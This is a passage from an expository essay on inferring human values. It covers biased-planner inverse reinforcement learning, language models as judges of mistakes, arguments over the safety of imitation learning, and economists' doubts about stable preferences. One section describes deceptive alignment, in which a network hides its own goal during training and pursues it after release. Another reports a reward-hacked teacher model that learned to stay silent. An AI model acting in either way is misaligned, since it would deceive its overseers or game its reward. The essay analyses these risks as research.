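The judgements of 100 participants were closer to those of the joint method. However, Rane and colleagues asked each participant directly whether the walker realised she could use the openings, and the question may have suggested the idea to them.

### Naming the bias

Ada's case is harder because she sees both desserts and can reach either. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) start from a similar case, a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They write down specific biases and false beliefs that might explain the smoking, and have a program infer these along with the person's preferences.

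Their main example is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the person's impatience. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, that person switches to the $100. A *naive* person doesn't foresee such reversals, while a *sophisticated* person does and plans around them.

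In their main scenario, Alice takes the shortest road to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. An identical doughnut shop stood closer to her starting point, so her route was inefficient whichever food she preferred. Some invented numbers show how naive planning explains it. A doughnut gives Alice 10 on arrival and −7 one step later, while the café gives her 4 and then 6. The nearer doughnut shop is three steps away, the one on her road is four and the café is six. With k at 1, the values are:

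| Place | Undiscounted total | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 3 | 1.10 | – |
| Doughnut shop on the road | 3 | 0.83 | 6.50 |
| Vegetarian café | 10 | 1.32 | 2.83 |

Alice sets out for the café because, when she leaves, it is the option she values most. At the door of the doughnut shop, the pleasure of a doughnut is immediate and the downside comes later, so she goes in.

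An observer can infer Alice's preferences from her route. If the café's rewards were a fifth smaller, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop. If they were two and a half times as large, she would have walked past the second doughnut shop. Her detour therefore indicates that she prefers the café overall, and limits how strong that preference can be. A model without the bias has to treat the episode as noise.

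Temptation is only one possible explanation. Alice may not have known about the nearer shop, or she may like the second one better. Evans and colleagues' program assigns a probability to each explanation. When they asked 71 people to explain either Alice's route or a similar one in their own words, most of the answers fell into categories that the program could represent. The program's three most likely explanations for each route also matched people's.

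The last experiment gives less support to the idea that people largely agree about each other's aims. Fifty participants saw a short story about lunch in which one person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a long route to the café that avoided the doughnut shop. The program put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of the participants thought the person did. Evans and colleagues present this as a match, and it does count against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most. But with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, 54 per cent is indistinguishable from an even split. If people divide almost equally over a case this simple, a machine that reproduced their judgements would often give no clear answer about what someone prefers.

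A program is also limited to the biases that someone has given it. Evans and colleagues' program can represent Ada as giving in to a dessert in front of her, but a programmer would have to add another bias to represent her as someone who enjoys cake yet orders fruit ahead of time to feel virtuous. Even including the right bias may not be enough to identify a person's values. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that several rewards can still fit the behaviour of people who discount in ways like Alice's.

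Neuroscience could help researchers decide which biases to include. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) bases its planner on studies of the brain, in which a fast system suggests an action that a slower one can change with some mental effort. Ada's fast system might suggest cake every evening, and her slow system might override it one evening in five. This gives the sister a reason beyond Ada's behaviour to prefer the temptation explanation to a list of habits. She still has to assume that the slow system's choices reflect Ada's values. If Ada loves cake and turns it down only because she dreads her mother's remarks, the sister will wrongly conclude that Ada would rather not eat it.

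Researchers can also choose more informative behaviour to observe. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor deciding whom to treat, and whose preferences consist of a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. A cautious doctor and a relaxed one act alike when every patient is obviously ill or obviously healthy, but doubtful cases reveal their different priorities. A doctor who treats everyone with more than a 20 per cent chance of illness acts as if missing an illness were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. The paper proves that uncertain decisions make the trade-off easier to identify, even when the decision-maker is not optimal. Given Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, such a result must rely on an assumption that limits how the doctor's decisions can depart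 from optimal ones. Under that kind of assumption, better-chosen observations can reveal preferences that more observations of the same kind, such as another million of Ada's evenings, could not.

### Asking a language model which acts are mistakes

Listing every human bias by hand looks hopeless, but people have already described many of them in ordinary prose. They often write about what others wanted, got wrong and regretted. A language model that predicts such writing well has probably learned many of the judgements in it.

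These judgements depend on context. If a chess champion makes a weak move in a match for a large prize, most people assume he made a mistake. If he makes the same move against his young daughter, they may suspect he wants her to enjoy the game. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave sensible answers to both versions of this story in an informal test.

An engineer can use this knowledge in two ways. The first is to describe Ada's evenings to the model and ask which of her choices were mistakes. The second is to use the model as a planner, asking how someone with a given aim would behave and then using Bayes's rule to infer Ada's aim from what she did. The second way relies on descriptions of what people do, which are more common and probably more accurate than explanations of why they do it. But someone has to put each possible aim into words, and a person's values may be too complicated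 for that.

Ada's orders fit both stories equally well, temptation at the table and virtue a day ahead. A language model might rate the temptation story eight times as plausible, because so many people write about giving in to dessert. The sister would then have odds of 8 to 1 that Ada wants fruit, but those odds would come entirely from a prior based on what people write about one another.

One objection is that writing is also behaviour, so Ada's lookup table already includes what she writes and the theorem still applies. Adding other people's writing to the table doesn't change this, because a planner under which everyone misreports their regrets would fit all the text ever written.

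This objection is correct. Anyone who uses the model's answers is making an extra assumption, that people are usually right when they call something a mistake, and the text can't establish that. But the assumption is short, and people make it whenever they believe a friend who regrets something. It could also replace the thousand separate judgements that a full account of Ada might need. The theorem still holds, but the assumption it requires becomes much easier to supply, which is real progress towards the error model that Christiano considered so hard to write.

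The drawback is that the model also learns the mistakes its writers share. If most of them describe every dessert as a lapse, it may classify Ada's harmless pleasures as lapses too. When cultures explain the same act differently, someone has to choose whose explanation to use. Ada's own statements would help, because she knows more about her evenings than the average writer does. But her statements are biased too, and she may tell her sister what she thinks her sister wants to hear. A model could also use a word like "flourishing" flawlessly in conversation and still apply it badly to situations that no one has written about.

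### Inferring values from other values

Even if we interpreted someone's behaviour perfectly, we would miss most of what they care about, because most of it never comes up. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health, rather than from how the cousin behaves around scorpions.

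De Font-Reaulx argues that people want many things only because they expect them to lead to something else. He expresses this in a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's expected effects on other outcomes the person values

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each expected effect is how much better the person expects things to go if o happens than if it doesn't. Suppose Ada rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 20 to 8 per cent. The vaccination's expected effect is then worth 0.12 × 100 = 12 to her. If she dislikes needles, so that r is −3, the vaccination's total value is 12 − 3 = 9.

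Inference between motives and behavior works in both directions. Someone who knows that Ada fears flu and trusts vaccines can predict that she will want a flu vaccine, and someone who sees her getting vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx warns that inverse reinforcement learning could mistakenly treat vaccination as rewarding in itself, which might lead a machine to offer her vaccinations that do her no good.

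If he is right that human values have this structure, the correct account of a person may be shorter than Mindermann and Armstrong conjectured, because a few basic values and a set of beliefs could generate thousands of specific wants. That would still not help an observer tell a reward from its opposite.

The method also needs some values to start from. If the sister knows that Ada wants to be healthy and believes fruit is good for her, she can infer that Ada has a reason to want fruit. But to compare that reason with the pleasure of cake, the sister needs r for cake, and her only evidence for it is the behaviour she was trying to interpret.

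De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a machine should act on a value that depends on a false belief. Suppose a man values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. A machine could correctly infer the value, the false belief and the connection between them, but its designers would still have to decide whether it should fetch his cigarettes.

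## The case for imitating people without inferring their values

Every proposal so far tries to separate what Ada wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. A developer could skip this step and build a machine that does whatever a person would do in its place. This requires only a good forecast of human behaviour, which more data and computing power can improve. The developer doesn't have to choose a planner, a prior over rewards or a list of biases. The machine will repeat human mistakes, but defenders of this approach accept them in order to avoid mistakes no person would make.

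### Would a good imitator do what no person has done?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most developed defence in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then let everyone die. A machine that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably do neither. Their conclusion is only about human extinction, not about other harms such as fraud, which an imitator of fraudsters would still commit.

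An accurate copy of a person can't take over the world if people can't, because its plans are the plans a person would make. This answers the objection that people may have lacked the ability to take over the world rather than the will, and that we have no record of what someone with that ability would do. Cohen and Hutter use the same point against the worry that an imitator might continue a story in which a superintelligent machine conquers the world. A human author who writes that the machine wins still can't write a plan that would work, so an accurate copy of the author can't either.

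The defence is weaker if somebody runs a million fast copies of the imitator and puts them in charge of something. No person has been in that position, so the copies have no human behaviour to imitate and have to extrapolate.

### Planners hidden inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that imitation is dangerous, most of which involve part of the imitator pursuing its own goal. One, from David Krueger, starts from the fact that "do X in the best possible way" is often a shorter description than "do X as a person would". If some of the recorded behaviour happens to look optimal, the imitator may learn the shorter description and then do X optimally, which could include seizing every resource that might help.

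They reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data. A model in which people act like people nearly everywhere, but like perfect optimisers in a few special contexts, is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Nobody has ever acted optimally in the relevant sense, since even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't take over the world to make sure the wording is right.

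This reply is convincing about a finished predictor, but less so about one that is still learning. Krueger made that point in 2019, in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, a LessWrong post that proposed building such imitators. He called an earlier version of the reply a very good argument, but he expected a neural network to discover planning in general before it learned the limits and shortcuts of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. The danger depends on what the network can do during that period. If developers only compare its predictions with a fixed record, it has little opportunity to act on a plan.

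The argument from deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019, is harder to dismiss. Suppose training produces a network that contains a planner with its own goal. The planner works out that it is in training and that if it imitates people poorly, training will change its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. It therefore imitates people perfectly until the developers release it, and then pursues its goal. Its training record would look the same as an honest imitator's.

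Cohen and Hutter give two replies:

- The planner needs beliefs that training gives it no reason to form. It would be useful to the network only for predicting the next human action, and for that it can treat its world as ending when the computation ends. It may know a great deal about the Earth without ever representing its own outputs as affecting it.
- The network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only contribution is to approve that part's answer, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore wear the planner away or put its parameters to better use.

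They admit that the second reply is not conclusive. It depends on how the network is built, and it gets more complicated when the planner and the imitating part share parameters. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might happen, and their examples concerned reinforcement learners. Neither side has shown how likely deception is in an imitator.

Another participant in the 2019 discussion connected this worry to values, arguing that a little data can show that people pursue goals, but it takes a lot to show exactly which goals. An imitator with too little data might therefore pursue the wrong ones competently. The post's author replied that small errors about values would not end the world, because an imitator would have to be wildly inaccurate to model a person as indifferent to human life. If that is right, an imitator can be roughly safe even if it has only an approximate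 model of what people care about.

### When the machine cannot match the person

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a different weakness. He grants that a perfect copycat would never do anything its user wouldn't do, and that this rules out most catastrophes simply and robustly. But machines and people have different abilities, so in any rich domain most real machines can't match the person exactly. An imperfect mimic's behavior then depends on what counts as the closest match.

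In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the other 5 per cent of the time the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks only by taking 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as she does. Suppose we score it by how often its behaviour on a trial would match hers:

| Robot's behaviour | Towers built | Chance of matching the person on a trial |
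|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | 95% | 0.25% |
| Always fails | 0% | 5% |

The best mimic by this measure never builds a tower. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's leads to the same result. The divergence is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does, but only log 20, or about 3, if the robot always fails. The user wants the robot to stack slowly and succeed, but doing so would not make it a better mimic.

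*Just Imitate Humans?* replies that ordinary sequence prediction avoids the problem. Like the mimic of Ada's evenings, a predictor scores best when its probabilities match the recorded frequencies, here 95 per cent for fast stacking and 5 per cent for a collapse. With enough data, an imitator will therefore learn whatever it can of the person's behaviour. On this view, the robot that always fails has had too few examples or uses a bad approximation, and anyone who wants slow stacking wants a safe machine that solves the task, which is more than imitation offers.

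The reply gives "the best imitation" a definite meaning, but it doesn't ensure that the best imitation is useful. If the robot is so clumsy that it can stack quickly at most 1 per cent of the time, it gets its best score by doing so 1 per cent of the time and failing the other 99. Language models can fail in a similar way even though they can produce any word. Suppose a model could multiply two large numbers by writing out ten steps, but the people in its training text used calculators and wrote down only the answers. A model that imitates them will write an answer straight away, and the answer will often be wrong.

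Christiano thinks the sensible response for now is to fall back on maximisation. A developer could infer a reward and maximise it, or maximise a rater's score for how well the machine's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. But inferring a reward brings back the problem that imitation was supposed to avoid.

### Doing the task in a way the machine can copy

Christiano proposes a fix in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which extends the suggestion that a human player stop collecting stars the program can't reach. The players are again Hugh, Arthur the imitator and Eva the classifier, but Hugh now always completes the task and tries to do it as Arthur would. When stacking blocks, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds and take care never to knock them over. Eva then can't identify Arthur by his slow stacking, but she can if he knocks the blocks over.

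Nobody in this game rewards Arthur for results in the world. The only search for a good way to do the task happens in Hugh's head, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But Arthur learns only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all. Hugh also has to understand what Eva looks for, which may be difficult when Eva is a large neural network. *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests that the scheme may combine the worst of imitation and maximisation, or at least do no better than imitation. That seems too harsh for the blocks task, where Hugh's adjustment turns a robot that always fails into one that always succeeds.

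### How far a copy can exceed the original

An exact copy of Ada makes her mistakes as often as she does, because correcting them would take an error model, but it can still get more done. *Just Imitate Humans?* describes a hypothetical project that records a household of people at a computer, trains an imitator on what they type, and runs many copies much faster than a person thinks. A copy running at 100 times Ada's speed would make a century of her decisions in a year. Christiano would also let the person work with AI assistants during the demonstrations. One machine might learn basic movements, and a second could then learn from a person directing the first. The second machine would imitate the pair, which can do more than the person alone.

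Speed may help less than it appears to. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitators can copy what a person knows but not how a person learns over years. He imagines a language model that watches another program teach itself an Atari game over a million rounds by changing its own parameters. The model's parameters stay fixed once its training ends, so it would have to reproduce all those changes within its temporary calculations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but Byrnes thinks real ones can't. If he is right, a century of Ada's imitated decisions would lack most of what she would have learned in that time.

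Others in the discussion think a model could make up for this by writing notes to itself, especially if reinforcement learning teaches it to write useful ones. Byrnes predicts that a model whose training data contained no linear algebra would make no progress in the subject, even with textbooks to consult. He says nobody has done the experiment.

Imitators can also outperform the people they copy by cancelling out their errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data when they sampled at a low temperature, which makes likely moves even more likely. Suppose players find the right move 60 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly between two blunders. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the right move rises to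 82 per cent. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the players' errors must be uncorrelated. It also describes how a model can draw on different experts in their own specialities and combine what they know, though its framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

Low-temperature sampling treats the rarer choice as the mistake, as does a program that maximises log π. In chess, the results of games can confirm this, but there is no such check for Ada's evenings.

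### Adding reinforcement learning

Developers of the strongest systems add reinforcement learning to imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive starting model. Commenters on Byrnes's post in 2026 also treat reinforcement learning as a normal part of training, and one mentions in passing that the models solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which few people can do. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover such systems. They say that reinforcement learners that plan over the long term pose a much larger risk, because developers train them to be as competent as possible.

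The penalty may not preserve most of the safety of imitation. Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open language model, playing a teacher. They rewarded it for positive replies from a simulated student and limited its total divergence from the original model over the conversation. With a limit of 20 units, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half marks. With a limit of 10, it was still silent much of the time. That limit roughly allows behaviour that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers stonewall their students even that often.

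They explain that a predictor in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out simple behaviour that the person would never show, and that reinforcement learning steers towards whatever behaviour the predictor hasn't ruled out. They prove a version of this for an idealised predictor and find that more training data hardly helps.

Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the person. Suppose three models of Ada remain plausible at a restaurant:

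| | Cake | Fruit | Pear tart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model C | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Imitator | 50% | 10% | 0% |

The imitator's action probabilities add up to 60 per cent, so it asks for help the other 40 per cent of the time. As long as one of the models is correct, the imitator never takes an action more often than Ada would. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for large models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour may limit how capable a machine can become. A developer who relies on imitation for safety may therefore have to accept weaker performance than competitors who don't. *Just Imitate Humans?* concedes that every serious laboratory would have to be persuaded to do the same.

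Successfully imitating Ada would not reveal her values. The imitator's builders still have to choose whom to copy, and the post suggests happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Cohen and colleagues require only that the people be trusted to avoid the particular disasters at issue. Choosing such people is much easier than working out what they want, and it is enough for someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe. But a copy of Ada would keep choosing cake four evenings out of five, and if her sister asked it whether cake was good for her, it would answer as Ada would.

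## The case that there is no single value function to recover

Some economists and philosophers think Ada may have cravings, habits and opinions about her health without having anything that ranks cake against fruit once and for all. They reject her sister's assumption that Ada really wants one dessert more than the other and that the hard part is finding out which. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone can't single out the right reward from the many that fit it, but if these critics are correct, none of those rewards is the right one.

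### The rational agent inside the person

Economists usually measure the benefit of a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which works only if those preferences are stable. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which they were not. Students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational because both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money, but it doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

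Many behavioural economists respond to inconsistent choices with *preference purification*. They treat the inconsistencies as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and use the result to measure her welfare. Adding an error model to inverse reinforcement learning follows much the same plan. Infante and colleagues object that these economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. In this picture, attention, memory and willpower belong to the shell and can fail, while the agent inside always knows what it wants. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent.

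Their test case involves Ada's two desserts, cream cake and fruit. Joe takes whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and would pay slightly more to have it. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If he concluded that fruit was better, he would take the fruit. But he may know exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and still find that nothing settles how to weigh one against the other. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and taking it breaks no rule of sound reasoning. In that case, removing all of Joe's mistakes would leave his choices as dependent on the display as before.

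Infante and colleagues argue that even if a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, this doesn't show that Joe had such a ranking all along. SuperReasoner, who is imaginary, would have to make up a ranking to meet the requirement, arbitrarily if necessary.

They find the same difficulty in a famous case of self-correction. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice ruled out that combination. He then asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference. Savage thought he had corrected an error, but he could also have restored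 consistency by reversing the first preference, and his theory didn't favour either change. He relied on his answer to the last question because he felt surer of it.

This argument allows that some choices are plain mistakes. Someone who pays the higher of two tariffs for identical electricity is making a mistake, because the prices rank the tariffs whatever she thinks of them. Nothing ranks cake and fruit in this way, and ordering in advance doesn't supply a ranking either. Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even for the same delivery time. Ada's order a day ahead, which looked like her considered judgement, may also depend on when she last ate.

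The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification the article attacks, questioned in a reply whether such preferences lack a psychological basis. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Another defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, drops the inner agent and relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). Purifying Ada's preferences would then mean making them coherent, without any claim about a hidden reasoner. That avoids the doubtful psychology, but Savage's preferences could be made coherent in more than one way, and Ada's probably can too.

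Infante and colleagues only suppose that SuperReasoner is undecided. They know of no argument that reasoning must always settle such a choice, but they haven't shown that it fails to settle Ada's. She might have a stable ranking that her dinners obscure. Their argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes she has one.

### Prices that start from a random number

*Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, gives evidence from six experiments that people sometimes have no ranking to reveal. In one, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they wrote down whether they would buy it for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to real purchases. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of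 $55.64 for the keyboard, compared with $16.09 for those in the lowest fifth. Yet more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

A sceptic might say that the students simply didn't know what keyboards cost. Ariely and colleagues therefore turned to an experience with no market price, an unpleasant noise played through headphones. Participants heard a sample and answered a hypothetical question about hearing it again for a stated payment, the anchor. They then named the smallest payment they would really accept. The experimenters drew a price at random and played the noise only if it was higher than the participant's, so honesty was the best strategy. The later experiments changed the stakes, the setting and what participants gave up:

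| What the experimenters measured | Participants | Low anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment demanded for 10 to 60 seconds of noise | 132 | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| The same for 100 to 600 seconds, with social security digits as the anchor | 90 | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| Average payment per sound in an auction | 53 | 8 cents | 59 cents |
| Longest noise accepted to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade | 59 | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

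The effect didn't fade as people gained experience with the noise. After nine rounds of the first of these experiments, the low-anchor and high-anchor groups were no closer together. In the auctions, bids converged within each group of six to eight people, but the level they converged to depended on the group's anchor. In a further experiment with 44 participants, the first anchor mattered more than the latest one. Each participant saw three anchors in a row, each with a different noise. Those who began with 10 cents and ended with 90 asked for 45 cents for the last noise, while those who saw the same anchors in reverse order asked for 63 cents.

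Ariely and colleagues conclude that people often begin with only a range of acceptable prices. An arbitrary influence settles the first choice within that range, and later choices stay consistent with it. In the experiment with 132 participants, the average price rose from 28 cents for 10 seconds of noise to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. Such orderly choices would mislead a program that used inverse reinforcement learning. Its reward function could fit them well and predict the next one, even though an irrelevant number had set the overall level of the prices.

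A perfect mimic would make better predictions, since it would reproduce the price each participant would ask after any anchor. An engineer would still have to decide which anchor, if any, reveals the true price. Even participants given no anchor, who asked for 44 cents on average, had been shown the same range of possible prices as everyone else, from 5 to 100 cents. It may be possible to ask for a price without suggesting any numbers, but that would only add an answer from another setting.

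In the second noise experiment, the anchors made no detectable difference to how participants ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering spoiled milk. The vinegar experiment counts against the explanation that people have firm views about which experiences are worse and only struggle to express them in money. It involved no prices, and the anchor still roughly doubled the noise that people would put up with. The weights in a reward function represent this kind of trade-off between one good or bad thing and another.

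People may sometimes not even know whether something is good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some participants had no settled view on this, although they had already sampled the experience. In such cases, an observer who can't tell whether the experience is a reward or a punishment would know no less than the person they are observing.

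In later work, Offerman and Ioannidis (2020) tried an anchoring manipulation on a large sample and it failed. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, finds a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early studies reported. A threefold difference in the price of a keyboard is hard to reconcile with any underlying value, whereas a small shift is what we would expect if people have a value but know it only roughly. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle position, which they attribute to most researchers, that people construct their preferences when a kind of choice is new to them. Ada has eaten dessert thousands of times, so her liking for cake may be far more settled than the price a student puts on listening to a noise, though her views on moving abroad or having children may not be.

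### Using choices without looking behind them

Even if people have no hidden ranking, an assistant needs some way to decide what is better for them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose one that uses only choices. They separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that affect the choice but shouldn't affect a planner's judgement, such as an anchor or the layout of a counter. They count an option x as better for a person than y only if x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, meaning that the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

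Suppose the lowest payment Ada would accept to listen to the noise is 40 cents after a low anchor, 60 cents after a high one, and somewhere in between for anchors in between. She always accepts 70 cents, so she is better off with the noise and the money, and she always refuses 30 cents, so she is better off without them. At 50 cents her answer depends on the anchor, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. The rule works as if each anchor produced a different Ada and the planner acted only when all of them agreed.

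Bernheim and Rangel prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, however erratic the person is, provided that the choices cover every finite set of options. They also prove that no other rule of this kind can rank more options without sometimes implying that a person could have done better than something she willingly chose. But the rule gives no ranking in the cases where help would be most useful. Ada sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit from the same table, so neither is unambiguously better, and an assistant that followed the rule could bring her either.

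To let the rule rank more options, they would discard choices that people make while misperceiving their options. American visitors to Britain, for instance, sometimes step into the road after checking only the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This mistake doesn't show that they want to be hit. Evidence from psychology or neuroscience could identify such cases. This works for inattention, but it doesn't help with Ada, who sees both desserts clearly. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle whether to trust what she picks in advance or what she picks at the table, where she may appreciate the cake more fully.

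Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for a consistent set of preferences, which they call *regularisation*. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. She can fit a consistent model to the answers to make a decision, without claiming that the patient secretly held those preferences. An engineer could likewise treat a reward function for Ada as a simplified summary that is good enough for buying groceries. Such a summary gives much weaker grounds for overruling Ada, because the engineer supplied part of its consistency.

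### What people do and what they endorse

What Ada does at dinner may conflict with what she says about it afterwards, and the same conflict occurs on a large scale on social media. Platforms often rank posts by how likely users are to click on, share or reply to them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. The researchers asked about 800 Twitter users to judge posts the platform's algorithm had picked for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the latest posts, and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. When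 the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, anger and hostility fell, though they warn that this ranking could reinforce echo chambers.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer a model of how this can happen in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their user has an impulsive system that may demand the next post and a reflective one that decides when the impulsive system is quiet. Some invented numbers show the consequence. Ada opens an app for a friend's news, which is worth 6 to her, and every post costs her 0.5 in time. After each post, her impulsive system demands another with a fixed probability, and otherwise she stops:

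| Chance of demanding another post | Average posts read | Value to Ada's reflective system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | −4 |

A platform that measured only how much she read would record steady improvement, even though by the last row she would be better off deleting the app. A program that treated more reading as more reward would make the same mistake.

Like the planner with a fast and a slow system, this model assumes that the reflective system's preferences are Ada's true ones. Infante and colleagues doubt that a person's slower, conscious thinking can supply true preferences. It evolved later than the automatic processes and may mainly support them, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce consistent decisions by itself. The audit finds a disagreement between clicks and answers, and one can accept that finding without assuming such a system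 exists or deciding whether the clicks or the answers represent the user.

Survey answers are behaviour too, and they can be as biased as what Ada tells her sister. Asking Ada which of her choices should count doesn't solve the problem, as Bernheim and Rangel explain in discussing choices between choices. Her answer is another choice made at a distance from the cake, so it isn't an impartial test of whether choices made at a distance should be trusted. Asking her which kind of answer to trust would produce yet another choice, and the questions have no natural end. People often have good reasons to give special weight to what someone endorses on reflection, but doing so remains an assumption.

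### Agreed standards in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly against the view that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should therefore be aligned with those preferences. A preference records that Ada ranks one option above another, but not her reasons, such as loyalty to a friend or pride in her cooking. Some of her values may also be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it places all outcomes on one scale even if Ada has no such scale.

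Some of the researchers who built the planning model for the gem mazes are thus sceptical about treating preferences as the final target. This is consistent with their model, because a program can infer the goal of a player who has walked towards a blue gem without assuming that one function covers everything the player cares about.

They propose that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. We expect a good accountant or nurse to act well without first working out a client's complete values. A shopping assistant for Ada might likewise have to follow her list, warn her about allergens and never exploit a weak moment to sell her something. It could do this without knowing whether she ultimately prefers cake.

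This makes the assistant's task easier, but Ada's wants still matter. If she asks for help with her diet in the morning and orders a cake at midnight, the standard has to determine which request prevails, and people will argue about that for the same reasons economists argue about mistakes. They can at least argue openly and change the rule later, whereas an engineer who builds the answer into an error model may settle the matter without anybody noticing.

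### Values as something in the brain

Most people contradict themselves, act against their principles and change their minds after a good conversation, none of which fits a fixed utility function. But values still guide what people do, so they must have some basis in the brain. One speculative account, which combines neuroscience with machine learning, holds that values are mostly concepts people learn through language and culture. On this account, the brain stores these concepts as webs of pleasant and unpleasant associations. They affect behaviour when people copy conduct that others approve of, or deliberately think about what an honest or a healthy person would do. Basic drives such as hunger influence these concepts but don't determine them.

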